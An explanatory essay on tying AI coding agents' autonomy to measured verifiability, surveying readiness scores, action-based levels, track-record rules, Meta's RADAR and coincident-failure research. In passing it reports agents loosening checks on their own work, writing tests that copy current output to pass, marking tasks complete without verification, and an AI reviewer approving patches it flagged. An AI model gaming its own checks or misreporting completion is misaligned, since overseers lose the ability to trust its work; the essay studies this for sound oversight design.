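# Using the measurable verifiability of an environment to decide how much autonomy an AI agent gets

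## The idea of letting checkability set an agent's autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as opening and editing files, running programs, reading the output and choosing what to do next. Most of the well-known ones write software. A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that someone reviews and then merges or closes. Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person must approve, and that limit is the agent's autonomy level. Levels range from only suggesting a change to merging it and deploying it to customers without review.

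Some developers and researchers propose measuring how reliably the automatic checks in a given setting would catch an error in an agent's work (the setting's verifiability) and using that measurement to decide how much the agent may do without approval. People review an agent's work to catch errors, so where automatic checks would catch them anyway, review adds less and the agent can do more alone. Nobody can observe verifiability directly, so the measurement has to use a stand-in, called a verifiability signal, such as how much of the program the tests execute, how strict the type rules are, or whether anyone has written a formal specification. A rule that allows or blocks an action depending on whether a measurement or check passes is called a gate. Under such a gate, an agent might merge small changes by itself in a thoroughly tested codebase but have to wait for a person in a poorly tested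 one.

At present, the limit on an agent's autonomy seems to change with the user's habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, use full automatic approval about 20% of the time; by 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Anthropic interprets the rise as growing trust, but adds that some of it may just reflect users eventually changing the default, which asks for approval of every action. Neither explanation involves the quality of the user's tests.

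### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of two blog posts about training AI models. In *Verifiability*, a short post from November 2025, Andrej Karpathy asked which tasks AI will take over first. He argued that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a task would be automated was whether someone could write down its steps, because programmers had to write programs by hand. With neural networks, he argued, the best predictor is whether a machine can score an attempt. The model can then practise the task, as long as the environment lets it start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each one.

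In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei points out that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Other ideas are easy to propose but hard to check. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this does people any good. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more checkable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. By checkable Wei means that people agree on what a good solution is, and that a check takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, tracks real quality closely and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. People can make a task more checkable by doing some work beforehand. Reading through someone's code to see whether it works is tedious, but with "test cases with ample coverage" anyone can check a solution quickly. Test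 coverage is now the most popular signal of checkability.

Eno Reyes, of the coding-agent company Factory, applied the idea to the workplace in a 2025 talk, *Making Codebases "Agent-Ready"*, which cites both posts, though neither discusses who should approve what. Reyes called software development "highly verifiable" and listed eight kinds of infrastructure that make it so, including tests, documentation, build systems and security checks. Human teams can manage with 50 or 60% test coverage because somebody also tries the product by hand, and with a build that fails every third time because everyone knows to run it again. Agents lack that background knowledge, so gaps in this infrastructure hold them back. According to Reyes, the limit on autonomous development is now an organization's "validation criteria" rather than the agent's capability.

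That is a strong claim from someone whose company helps customers assess this, and the five- to sevenfold gains Reyes promised are a forecast. The example at the end of the talk is also more cautious than the claim, because a developer looks at the agent's fix for a customer-reported problem and approves it before anything reaches production.

There is also a gap between the blog posts and how people now use them. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes two situations that "verifiability" covers. In one, the problem itself comes with a check, as when a coding task includes its own tests. In the other, an answer key exists for a set of related problems, such as old math competition problems. Both work for training, but a model trained with the answer key meets its next problem without one, and whoever receives the answer has no way to mark it. A check that is sometimes wrong can also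 still improve a model over thousands of training attempts, whereas a gate has to be right about each change it's used to judge.

The clearest research statement of the proposal is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), which avoids this problem because it is about delegation from the start. It defines verifiability as how difficult and costly it is to validate a task's outcome. Tomašev and colleagues think that where validation is easy, as with formally verified code, one party can delegate without trusting the other. Where it is hard, as in open-ended research, the delegator needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. Their rule of "contract-first decomposition" makes delegation depend on a precise way to verify the result. If a piece of work is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting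 it until each piece matches an available check, such as a unit test or a proof. This is a design on paper, but others have begun to build on it. *DelegateEval* (2026) extends the rule to the evaluation of whole platforms for personal agents.

### What verifiability leaves out

Calling an agent reliable can mean that it seldom makes mistakes, that it has done well so far, or that somebody would notice if it went wrong. Only the third meaning concerns verifiability, which depends mostly on the agent's surroundings.

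Capability is a property of the agent, measured by how often it gets a given kind of work right. A strong agent in a codebase with no checks will make few errors, but all of them will get through, while a weak agent in a thoroughly checked codebase will make many, most of which the checks will stop. Which arrangement lets more errors through depends on how many each agent makes and what share the checks catch. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) conclude that a narrow agent with strong evidence behind it may deserve broad use within its scope, while a more capable one should perhaps get less freedom if people can't easily check what it does. On that view, a better benchmark score alone is no reason to let an agent do more.

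An agent's past record is evidence of its capability, but not always reliable evidence. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents with a high reputation more autonomy and put the rest under spending caps and mandatory oversight. They also point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. And a good record in one codebase is no evidence of how good the tests are in the next.

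Reversibility is whether an error can be undone. A team can throw away a bad draft of an email, but it can't recall the email once the customer has read it. Most agent actions today seem reversible. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though its own model, Claude, did the classifying. But a team can reverse a mistake only after noticing it. A faulty billing change might take a minute to undo, yet overcharge customers for a year if nobody notices. Reversibility is therefore less useful where checks are poor.

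A rule based on checkability alone would treat a cosmetic edit and the deletion of a database the same way if the checks on both were equally good. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper, addresses this by requiring more confidence for more severe actions. The agent may act alone only if the probability that the action is in order reaches a threshold, which rises with the action's severity.

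### A fare function with a mistake in it

A small example shows what the usual signals measure. Suppose a bus company charges children 5 and everyone else 10, and counts 12-year-olds as children. An agent writes this:

```
def fare(age: int) -> int:
    if age < 12:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent has written "under 12" where the company meant "12 or under", so every 12-year-old pays double.

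The codebase has two tests, and both pass. A test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The first checks that the fare at age 8 is 5, and the second checks that the fare at age 40 is 10. The expected values, 5 and 10, are the oracle, the general name for whatever is used to decide whether an output is right. An oracle can be an assertion in a test, a type checker, a specification or a person looking at the screen. Someone has to supply the oracle, and different people supply different ones. Alperen Keles, writing about verification, asks whether any two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system.

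Coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that its tests execute. The test at age 8 runs the line that returns 5, and the test at age 40 runs the line that returns 10, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is also 100% because the "if" has come out both true and false, and condition coverage adds nothing because the "if" contains only one condition. Yet both tests pass despite the fault. Coverage would stay at 100% even if someone deleted both expected values and left two bare calls to the function, because it measures only which code ran, not whether the results were checked. A gate needs to measure fault detection, which is whether the tests fail when a fault is present.

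Mutation testing gets closer to that. A tool makes small deliberate faults in the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant; otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Six plausible mutants of the fare function fare as follows:

| Change to the program | Fare at 8 (expected 5) | Fare at 40 (expected 10) | Outcome |
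|---|---|---|---|
| "under 12" becomes "12 or under" | 5 | 10 | survives |
| "under 12" becomes "12 or over" | 10 | 5 | killed |
| the child fare becomes 6 | 6 | 10 | killed |
| the full fare becomes 11 | 5 | 11 | killed |
| everyone counts as a child | 5 | 5 | killed |
| nobody counts as a child | 10 | 10 | killed |

The mutation score is 5 out of 6, or 83%. The surviving mutant, in the first row, is the correct program, which the tool counted as a fault. Its survival shows that the tests don't check what happens at exactly 12, and a careful developer would add a test there. If the developer looks up the company's rule and writes 5 as the expected value, the new test fails and exposes the mistake. If the developer (or an agent asked to improve its tests) runs the program and copies its output, the test expects 10 and passes. That test also kills the last mutant and raises the mutation score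 to 100%, but it will fail if anyone corrects the fare.

A type checker examines a program without running it and confirms that each value is of the right kind. Here the age and the fare must both be whole numbers. Both are, so the checker reports nothing, since 10 is as much a whole number as 5. It would report an error if another part of the program passed in the word "twelve". Type strictness depends on how much of a program must pass the checker before the program runs, and how few exemptions the team allows. Exemptions can be informal. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a practitioner's account of building an application with AI, describes running a type checker, test coverage and mutation testing alongside a coding agent. When the agent left a value without a proper type, the practitioner had it make "a judgment call" and, if it preferred to leave the code unchanged,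 switch off the warning and write down why. Reviewers can then see the exemptions, but the agent can loosen one of the checks on its own work.

A formal specification states mathematically what a program must do, and a machine can check a proof that the program satisfies it. For the fare, it might require that for every whole number *a* ≥ 0, fare(*a*) = 5 if *a* ≤ 12 and fare(*a*) = 10 if *a* > 12. This covers every age, not just the two that were tested. The agent's program can't be proved to satisfy the specification, which requires 5 at *a* = 12, where the program returns 10. But if whoever wrote the specification had also understood the rule as "under 12", the proof would succeed, and the company would have a mathematically verified program that overcharges 12-year-olds.

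### Why software is easier to check than most work

The fare function is about as checkable as work gets, even with its bug. Anyone can run it a million times for free on a copy that no passenger uses. Zhu and Cai give similar reasons why software in general is checkable: an agent can work in an isolated environment, version control shows which lines it changed, tests act as a partial specification that a machine can run, and a team can often undo a change that fails. Programmers built most of these tools over decades for their own use, before agents existed, and the tools probably help explain why software accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample. Zhu and Cai add that tests capture only part of what people intend, and that tests an agent generates can share its mistaken assumptions, as the copied test at age 12 does.

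Other settings offer less to check an agent's actions against. An agent that operates websites by mouse and keyboard works from what is on the screen, but the effect of a click can depend on window layout, timing and state that the page doesn't show. The page may look right even though the agent has changed the wrong account. Often no ready-made check exists. Armesto and Kolb give the example of the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." Software can confirm that a flight exists and lands in time, but whether booking it is right also depends on the current travel policy, the traveller's visa and who may approve the extra cost. Somebody has to establish those things before any check can use them. Physical work is harder still. Instruments drift out of calibration, liquids spill, and a faulty sensor can keep reporting plausible numbers. A laboratory can't restore yesterday's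 sample from a backup, so by the time someone catches an error, it may have used up the only material available.

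## Published rules that tie autonomy to checkability

Since January 2026, several companies and researchers have published rules that a team could use to decide how much autonomy an agent gets. They agree that autonomy should depend on evidence, but they differ on whether that evidence should be about the codebase, the action or the agent's past work. Most of them number their levels, but the same number can mean different things. Factory's Level 3 is a grade for a codebase, while L3 in the academic proposals describes what an agent is allowed to do.

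### Factory's readiness levels

The idea in Eno Reyes's talk became a product in January 2026, which Factory's *Introducing Agent Readiness* (2026) describes. A language model examines a repository (a codebase together with its history) against more than 60 criteria, and the repository passes or fails each one. The criteria fall under eight "pillars": style and validation, build system, testing, documentation, development environment, observability, security and task discovery. Observability means logs and measurements that show what a running program is doing, and task discovery means clear descriptions of the work waiting to be done. The documentation, Factory's *Agent Readiness*, now lists a ninth pillar for product analytics and experiments. It gives these examples for the five levels:

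| Level | Name | Example criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional | README, linter (a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code), type checker, unit tests |
| 2 | Documented | Written instructions for agents, checks that run before each commit, protection of the main branch |
| 3 | Standardized | Integration tests (which run several parts together), scanning for leaked passwords, tracing, metrics |
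| 4 | Optimized | Fast test results, regular deployment, detection of tests that fail at random |
| 5 | Autonomous | "Self-improving systems" |

Every repository starts at Level 1 and unlocks the next level by passing 80% of the criteria at its current one. Factory calls Level 3 the "minimum bar for production-grade autonomous operation" and tells most teams to aim for it. At Level 3, agents can do routine maintenance, such as fixing bugs and upgrading the outside code a program relies on. Factory places the widely used web framework Express at only Level 2, the popular Python tools FastAPI and pytest at Level 3, and the database CockroachDB at Level 4.

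Factory's documents give three different requirements for Level 3. According to the launch post, a repository must pass 80% of the criteria for "that level and all previous levels", so a Level 3 repository has most of the Level 3 items. Under the documentation's rule, passing 80% of the Level 2 criteria unlocks Level 3, so a repository could reach it with no integration tests. In a white paper, Factory instead assigns points to each item, from 1 at Level 1 to 16 at Level 5, and requires 36 points for Level 3.

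The 80% rule also doesn't specify which 20% of the criteria a repository may fail. The white paper names five items for Level 1: a README, a linter, a type checker, a formatter and unit tests. If those were the only Level 1 criteria, a repository with no tests could pass the other four and still move up. Most criteria also check only whether a file or setting exists, so the bus-fare program would get credit for its type checker and two unit tests, even though none of them catches its mistake.

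Factory sells coding agents, so it matters whether anyone has compared its levels with results. The launch post only gives figures for how consistent the score is. Variance between runs on the same repository averaged 7% and sometimes reached 14.5%. It fell to 0.6% across nine test repositories when Factory had the model start from the repository's previous report, but the model will then also tend to repeat mistakes in that report.

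Factory suggests that agents do better work at higher readiness levels, but gives no data. Its *How to measure agent readiness* (2026) states that higher readiness "maps directly to how much you can delegate". The white paper more cautiously calls readiness a "leading indicator" and advises customers to track results alongside it, such as how quickly they recover from incidents. A product page, also called *Agent Readiness*, offers customers before-and-after tracking of agent success rates but gives no rates. *Introducing Agent Effectiveness* (2026) announces a Factory tool that links agent use to delivery speed and finished work. Factory seems able to run a validation study, since it can collect both levels and outcomes, but none of these publications compares the two.

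A developer who had built a different readiness score did test it, in wshoffner.dev's *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't*. Adding three text files to a repository raised its score from 66 to 95 out of 100, with no change to the code or the tests. The developer then asked agents the same questions about the code with and without the files. All 52 runs gave the right answer, and costs varied too much to show a saving. The questions were too easy to show whether readiness makes agents more successful.

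Factory's own agent doesn't use the readiness score to decide what it may do. Factory's *Autonomy Level* explains that the user picks Off, Low, Medium or High, and the agent generally runs any command at or below that risk level without asking. Saving a change to the local history counts as medium risk, and pushing it to a shared server counts as high. An organization can cap the setting, but readiness doesn't affect it, so a user could choose High in a Level 1 repository. Customers can build a readiness gate themselves through Factory's programming interface, but otherwise Factory only advises linking autonomy to readiness.

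Understanding Data, a site about working with agents, has a 20-question self-assessment in *Your autonomy level is a property of the repo*. The questions cover five areas, and the lowest-scoring area sets the agent's autonomy level. This is stricter than an 80% rule and suits a gate better, because good documentation can't catch the errors that missing tests let through. Its weakness is that the team grades itself.

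### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, starts from the action instead of the codebase. The framework is for security work, in which agents write code, defend running systems and attack them to find weaknesses. Five criteria determine how much autonomy each kind of action may have:

- Consequence is how much harm a wrong action would do.
- Reversibility, which Ghanem considers the most important of the five, includes how quickly someone can undo the action.
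- Time-criticality is high when the decision can't wait for a competent person to review it.
- Verifiability is high when something independent of the agent can check the property that matters. Analysis tools and proofs rate highest. If another AI model does the checking, someone must first measure whether it tends to miss the agent's errors in particular.
- Adversarial exposure is high when an attacker could influence the agent's inputs, or when the action touches the models or checks themselves.

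| Highest level allowed | Who does what | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | The agent acts. People hear afterwards or not at all. | Reversibility high, consequence low, verifiability high and adversarial exposure low |
| L3, bounded autonomy | The agent acts within limits that a person has set. A person can stop it and audits a sample. | Time-criticality high, with reversibility or verifiability also high; or every L4 condition except one |
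| L2, approved autonomy | The agent prepares the action and carries it out once a person approves. | Consequence high or reversibility low, with time for an informed review |
| L1, advisory | The agent proposes. A person decides and acts. | Verifiability low, with consequence or adversarial exposure high |
| L0, manual | A person acts. The agent may supply information. | None given |
| Always human | A person decides. | Changing the specification or the agent's limits, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a control, accepting remaining risk, signing off an incident |

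Fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of odd or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes, can qualify for L4, the top level. In an isolated copy, a crash harms nobody, a restart undoes it, a monitor can detect it without judgment, and outsiders have no way in. These meet all four conditions for L4, so the agent can keep fuzzing without telling anyone. On the live system, a crash is just as easy to detect, but customers lose the service. Ghanem limits tests against live systems to L2, with a person authorizing each target.

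Good checks can keep a merge of login code at L2 but can't raise it higher. An error could let a stranger into people's accounts, so the consequence is high. The team can reverse the merge in minutes but can't recall whatever the stranger has copied. Ghanem puts the action at L2, which fits because there is usually time for someone to review the code first. Better checks wouldn't raise it to L4, because even with a machine-checked proof of the login code, the consequence of an error in the specification would still be high. Worse checks could lower it to L1, the level for actions with low verifiability and high consequence.

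An action can also reach L3 without good checks. For example, rewording an internal help page is harmless, easy to undo and out of attackers' reach, but no tool can confirm that the new wording is better. It meets every L4 condition except verifiability, which is enough for L3. A change that misses L4 only because its consequence is high qualifies for L3 under the same exception, but it also fits L2, and Ghanem doesn't say which level applies.

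Ghanem reports no new experiment and lets whoever is accountable in each organization draw the line between "low" and "high". Two companies could therefore give the same merge different levels while both following the framework. Ghanem cites the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that autonomy can produce good results. Systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. This is good evidence that agents can do useful security work alone in a contained setting, but the contest didn't test whether the five criteria separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

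### Rules based on the agent's own work

A codebase can have excellent tests that the agent never runs. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) measures how often agents skip checking, using logs of 45 coding sessions. It estimates that no independent check followed the last edit in 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code (95% interval 17.1 to 35.7%). Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

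Khan and Kumar propose basing autonomy on rates like these. Their L0 agent only suggests code, and their L1 agent edits files with a person's approval. At L2 the agent can hand back work without approval at each step, as long as every claim of completion is backed by a check or carries a warning, the share of unchecked work stays below a target, and no passwords leak into the records. At L3 several agents can build on each other's work. This requires that checks back at least 95% of completion claims on a set of reference tasks, and that records trace each file version passed between sessions. In the logs, checks backed 42.2% of claims. At L4 the agent can merge and deploy within a policy, with a signed record of where each change came from and a test of whether each task succeeded.

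The system would also automatically lower an agent's level if, for example, a new version of the model left more work unchecked.

None of this is in force yet. The prototype only observes, and it records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. Khan and Kumar acknowledge that this must be fixed for L2 and above. All their sessions came from one developer using one product, and test suites made up only 4.5% of the checks. The agent mostly ran the script it had just edited, sent a request to a local copy of the program or opened the page in a browser. The developer could have learned little about that kind of checking from a coverage score for the codebase.

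*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of action, because hundreds of trouble-free service restarts are no evidence that an agent can replace passwords safely. The team records every proposal (including rejected ones), any changes the reviewer made and how the action turned out. The agent gets one more step of autonomy when that record supports it. The approval rate alone would be misleading, because if a reviewer corrects every database query before approving it, the rate is 100% even though an agent left alone would keep making the mistake. Irreversible and far-reaching actions always need a person's approval, however good the record.

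Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposed threshold for promotion, about 95% approval without changes, and notes that no measurement supports it. A short record also gives only a rough estimate of the approval rate. Nine approvals out of 10 and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for the first and from 83% to 94% for the second. To be 95% confident that an action fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the agent does it once a week, that takes 58 years. The team would also have to reassess the action after changing the model or its instructions. Jarmak concludes that for some actions, even a perfect record can't justify more autonomy.

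Meta already uses a rule of this kind on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some code changes without human review. One of Meta's coding agents works from prewritten instructions called runbooks, and each runbook must qualify on its own record. Over 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few changes reversed or rejected, and produced enough merged changes to judge by. Every change must then pass fixed rules, a model that predicts the risk of an incident, and a language model that reads the code. Approved runbooks with strong records can merge changes in the lower half of predicted risk, while others are limited to the lowest fifth. Meta also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter tests without human review. Adams and colleagues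 list no requirement for test coverage or strict types.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. This is more outcome evidence than the other rules have, but RADAR picks changes it predicts will be safe, so its rates should be lower whether or not skipping human review does harm. A fairer comparison would use similar low-risk changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues say their comparison is not a causal estimate.

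A team can also build a record of an agent's performance before it does any real work. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose testing agents for banks, insurers and hospitals in simulated scenarios, with more scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy. In their pilot, their method of generating scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common alternative. An agent could therefore pass every scenario without being tested on about half of the requirements.

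| Rule | What it measures | What it grants | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Files, tools and settings in a repository | A recommended scope of work | Repeatability of the score |
| Ghanem | Five properties of an action | A maximum level for that action | Argument from earlier studies |
| Khan and Kumar | Checks behind the agent's edits and claims | A level that the agent can lose | Baseline rates from one developer |
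| Jarmak | Approvals, corrections and outcomes for one kind of action | One more step for that kind of action | Research review, no tested threshold |
| Adams and colleagues | A runbook's record and each change's predicted risk | Merging without human review | Outcomes from Meta, not causal |
| Tuan and Sanyal | Behavior in simulated scenarios | Approval to deploy at a given level | Pilot of scenario coverage |

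### Scoring the codebase or the record

Factory wants the signals used to score a codebase to take less than five minutes per repository to measure. The score is also available before the first task, whereas an agent's track record starts empty and is partly out of date whenever the model changes. In Understanding Data's *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, a developer describes leaving agents to work overnight on a strictly typed, well-tested codebase, then having to supervise them closely on a client's old codebase with no types and unreliable tests. The developer used the same model for both, and only the codebase differed.

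A team can also add checks to its codebase to give agents more autonomy. CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026) describes a KubeStellar developer who almost gave up on coding agents, then concluded that for agents to do more, "the surrounding code has to measure more". Four months later, the project had 63 automated workflows and 32 nightly test suites. Without a rule, people may not add safeguards when they give agents more autonomy. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, and they didn't report more safeguards.

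The main objection is that one score for a whole repository is too coarse. It gives login code and help pages the same level, and good tests for old code may not cover the file the agent is about to change. Factory scores some criteria separately for each application in a shared repository, but even a score per application is much coarser than a score per change. Factory rates a whole organization by averaging its repositories' levels and rounding the result, so a company with half its repositories at Level 1 and half at Level 5 is rated Level 3.

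The score can also go out of date because the agent keeps changing the repository. A repository can pass on Monday and gain a large untested feature on Tuesday. Customers can schedule new reports, and Factory also sells an agent that works through the failed criteria, adding instructions for agents and missing test scaffolding. Some of this work is useful, but if the score controls autonomy, the agent is helping to raise its own limit, and it can satisfy "unit tests exist" with tests that copy the program's current output, as in the bus-fare example.

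An agent's record avoids some of these problems because it reflects what happened, but it includes only the errors that somebody noticed. Meta can count incidents because its engineers monitor the software after release. At a bus company that never checks its fares, the agent that overcharged every 12-year-old would have a clean record until a parent complained. Worse checks can make an agent's record look better, so a team that uses the record to decide how much autonomy to grant still needs to know how many errors its checks miss.

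## What a signal must predict: errors that escape the checks

A mistake reaches customers only if the agent makes it and the checks miss it. The escape probability is the chance that both happen on the same task. A verifiability signal is useful to a gate only to the extent that it predicts this probability.

Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the agent makes an error on task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checks miss the error if the agent makes it. The chance of an escape on that task is *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*). Averaging over all the tasks the agent receives (written E) gives:

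P(escape) = E[*b*·*t*] = E[*b*]·E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Most people would estimate the rate of errors that escape the checks as E[*b*]·E[*t*], the agent's average error rate times the checks' average miss rate. Adding the covariance, Cov(*b*, *t*), corrects this estimate. The covariance is positive if the checks tend to be worse on tasks where the agent errs more, and negative if they tend to be better there.

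The formula that Ghanem applies to agents goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee in the 1980s on programs that several teams write separately. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, use the example of an aircraft's flight control software to explain why the covariance is often positive. Landing in turbulent wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in calm air. If one program fails on some input, that input was probably hard, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to methods of finding faults. It seems to apply to agents as well, since a vague request full of special cases is hard both to carry out and to write tests for.

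### What the covariance can cost

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard:

| Tasks | Agent errs (*b*) | Checks miss the error (*t*) | Error escapes (*b*·*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Hard half | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, but the true escape probability is 0.09. The covariance accounts for the remaining 0.03. Seven of every eight errors happen on hard tasks, where the checks miss errors most often, so the average miss rate understates the share of this agent's errors that escape.

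The difference can change whether review is worthwhile. Suppose an escaped error costs the company 700, and reviewing a task costs 50 and catches every error. If the team assumes independence, it will estimate an expected loss without review of 0.06 × 700 = 42 per task and skip review. The true expected loss is 0.09 × 700 = 63, which is more than the 50 that review costs, so skipping it is a mistake.

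Suppose the team swaps its checks for others that miss half of the errors on easy tasks and a tenth of those on hard ones. The average miss rate is still 0.3, but the escape probability falls to 0.03 and the expected loss to 21, well below the cost of review. Someone who knew only the average miss rate couldn't tell the two sets of checks apart. Littlewood and colleagues think teams can realistically aim for this kind of benefit by combining different methods of finding faults, because one method can be strong where another is weak.

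No real review catches every error. With 63 at stake, a review that costs 50 is worth its cost only if it catches at least 79% of the errors that got past the checks. An AI reviewer would be cheaper, but it can identify a problem and still approve the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that look right but aren't. In 163 reviews the model named a specific concern about how the patch worked and approved it anyway, and in another 106 it raised no concern.

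### Measuring how far failures coincide

Ghanem proposes a measure called the coincident-failure ratio, written ρ:

ρ = P(escape) ÷ (P(error) × P(miss))

P(miss) is the rate at which the checks miss faults planted by someone other than the agent. In the example, ρ = 0.09 ÷ 0.06 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that errors escape as often as they would if the agent and its checks failed independently. A ratio above 1 means that the agent and its checks tend to fail together, and a ratio below 1 means that the checks catch the agent's errors more often than they catch the planted faults.

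There is a simpler way to read the ratio. Dividing P(escape) by P(error) gives the miss rate on the agent's own errors, so ρ is that miss rate divided by the miss rate on planted faults. A team could estimate it like this:

1. Give the agent 1,000 representative tasks and establish which results are wrong without relying on the checks under test, for instance by having people examine them closely. In the example, about 200 are wrong.
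2. Run the checks on those 200. They miss 90, or 45%.
3. Plant faults in correct solutions to the same tasks, spread evenly over them, and run the checks again. They miss 30%.
4. Divide 45% by 30% to get 1.5.

Mutation testing automates step 3, although mutants may not resemble an agent's mistakes. Step 1 takes the most work. If the team found only 20 wrong results and the checks missed 9 of them, the miss rate would still be 45%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 66%. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.2, even if the team knew the 30% exactly.

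Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each kind of fault, because a check can be independent of the agent on memory errors but tend to miss the same access-permission errors as the agent. The team should also remeasure the ratios whenever it changes the model behind the agent or the check.

Ghanem's highest autonomy level requires a ratio close to 1, but that can't be enough by itself. Checks that miss 90% of all faults, whoever made them, have a ratio of 1 and are nearly useless. If checks miss 1% of planted faults and 5% of the agent's own, the ratio is 5, but only one error per 100 tasks would escape if the agent errs on a fifth of its tasks. A gate should use the escape probability, and the ratio is better for showing how far a test with planted faults can mislead.

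The team also needs to run the checks on correct work. As *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out, a check can catch every fault by flagging everything. Its escape probability would be zero, but people would still have to review every task.

Some studies have measured one of the two miss rates in ρ. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave AI models 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable, and asked them to review it for security. They missed 21.3%. To calculate ρ, someone would also have to measure how often the same models miss vulnerabilities in code they didn't write.

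Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) make a closer comparison in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for standard programming exercises, leaving out those whose faults were easy to expose. Each model then wrote tests in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description. It also wrote tests in a conversation where the faulty program already appeared as the model's own answer, as when a developer asks an agent for code and then for tests. The tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while those written after the code detected about 14%. Coverage doesn't explain the gap, because both kinds of tests executed more than 95% of the lines on average for every model.

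In terms of the formula, having the faulty code in view raised the miss rate from about 75% to 86%. This increase shows that *t* isn't fixed by the task alone, since the same model can write weaker checks just because it has already made the mistake. The increase is not ρ, because the same model wrote both sets of tests. If it misunderstood the description in the same way each time, both sets would miss the error.

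### Programs that fail together

The longest line of evidence on coincident failures comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. It is relevant to gates because a second program can serve as an oracle for the first. At least one program is wrong if their outputs differ, but when both make the same mistake, the outputs agree and the error escapes.

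*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, evaluates 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

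Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so habits learned from the same teachers don't fully explain the faults. The result covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions might help less than it would if the versions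 failed independently, but not that it was pointless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. It used the original specification and combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million inputs. Of those 48, 27 never failed, but the rest tended to fail on the same inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. The excess was much greater within a single language. For the 17 programs in Rust, the expected number was about 5 and the actual number was 419.

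Most of the failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different languages contained this mistake, so a team that checked one against another could have seen perfect agreement on a wrong answer.

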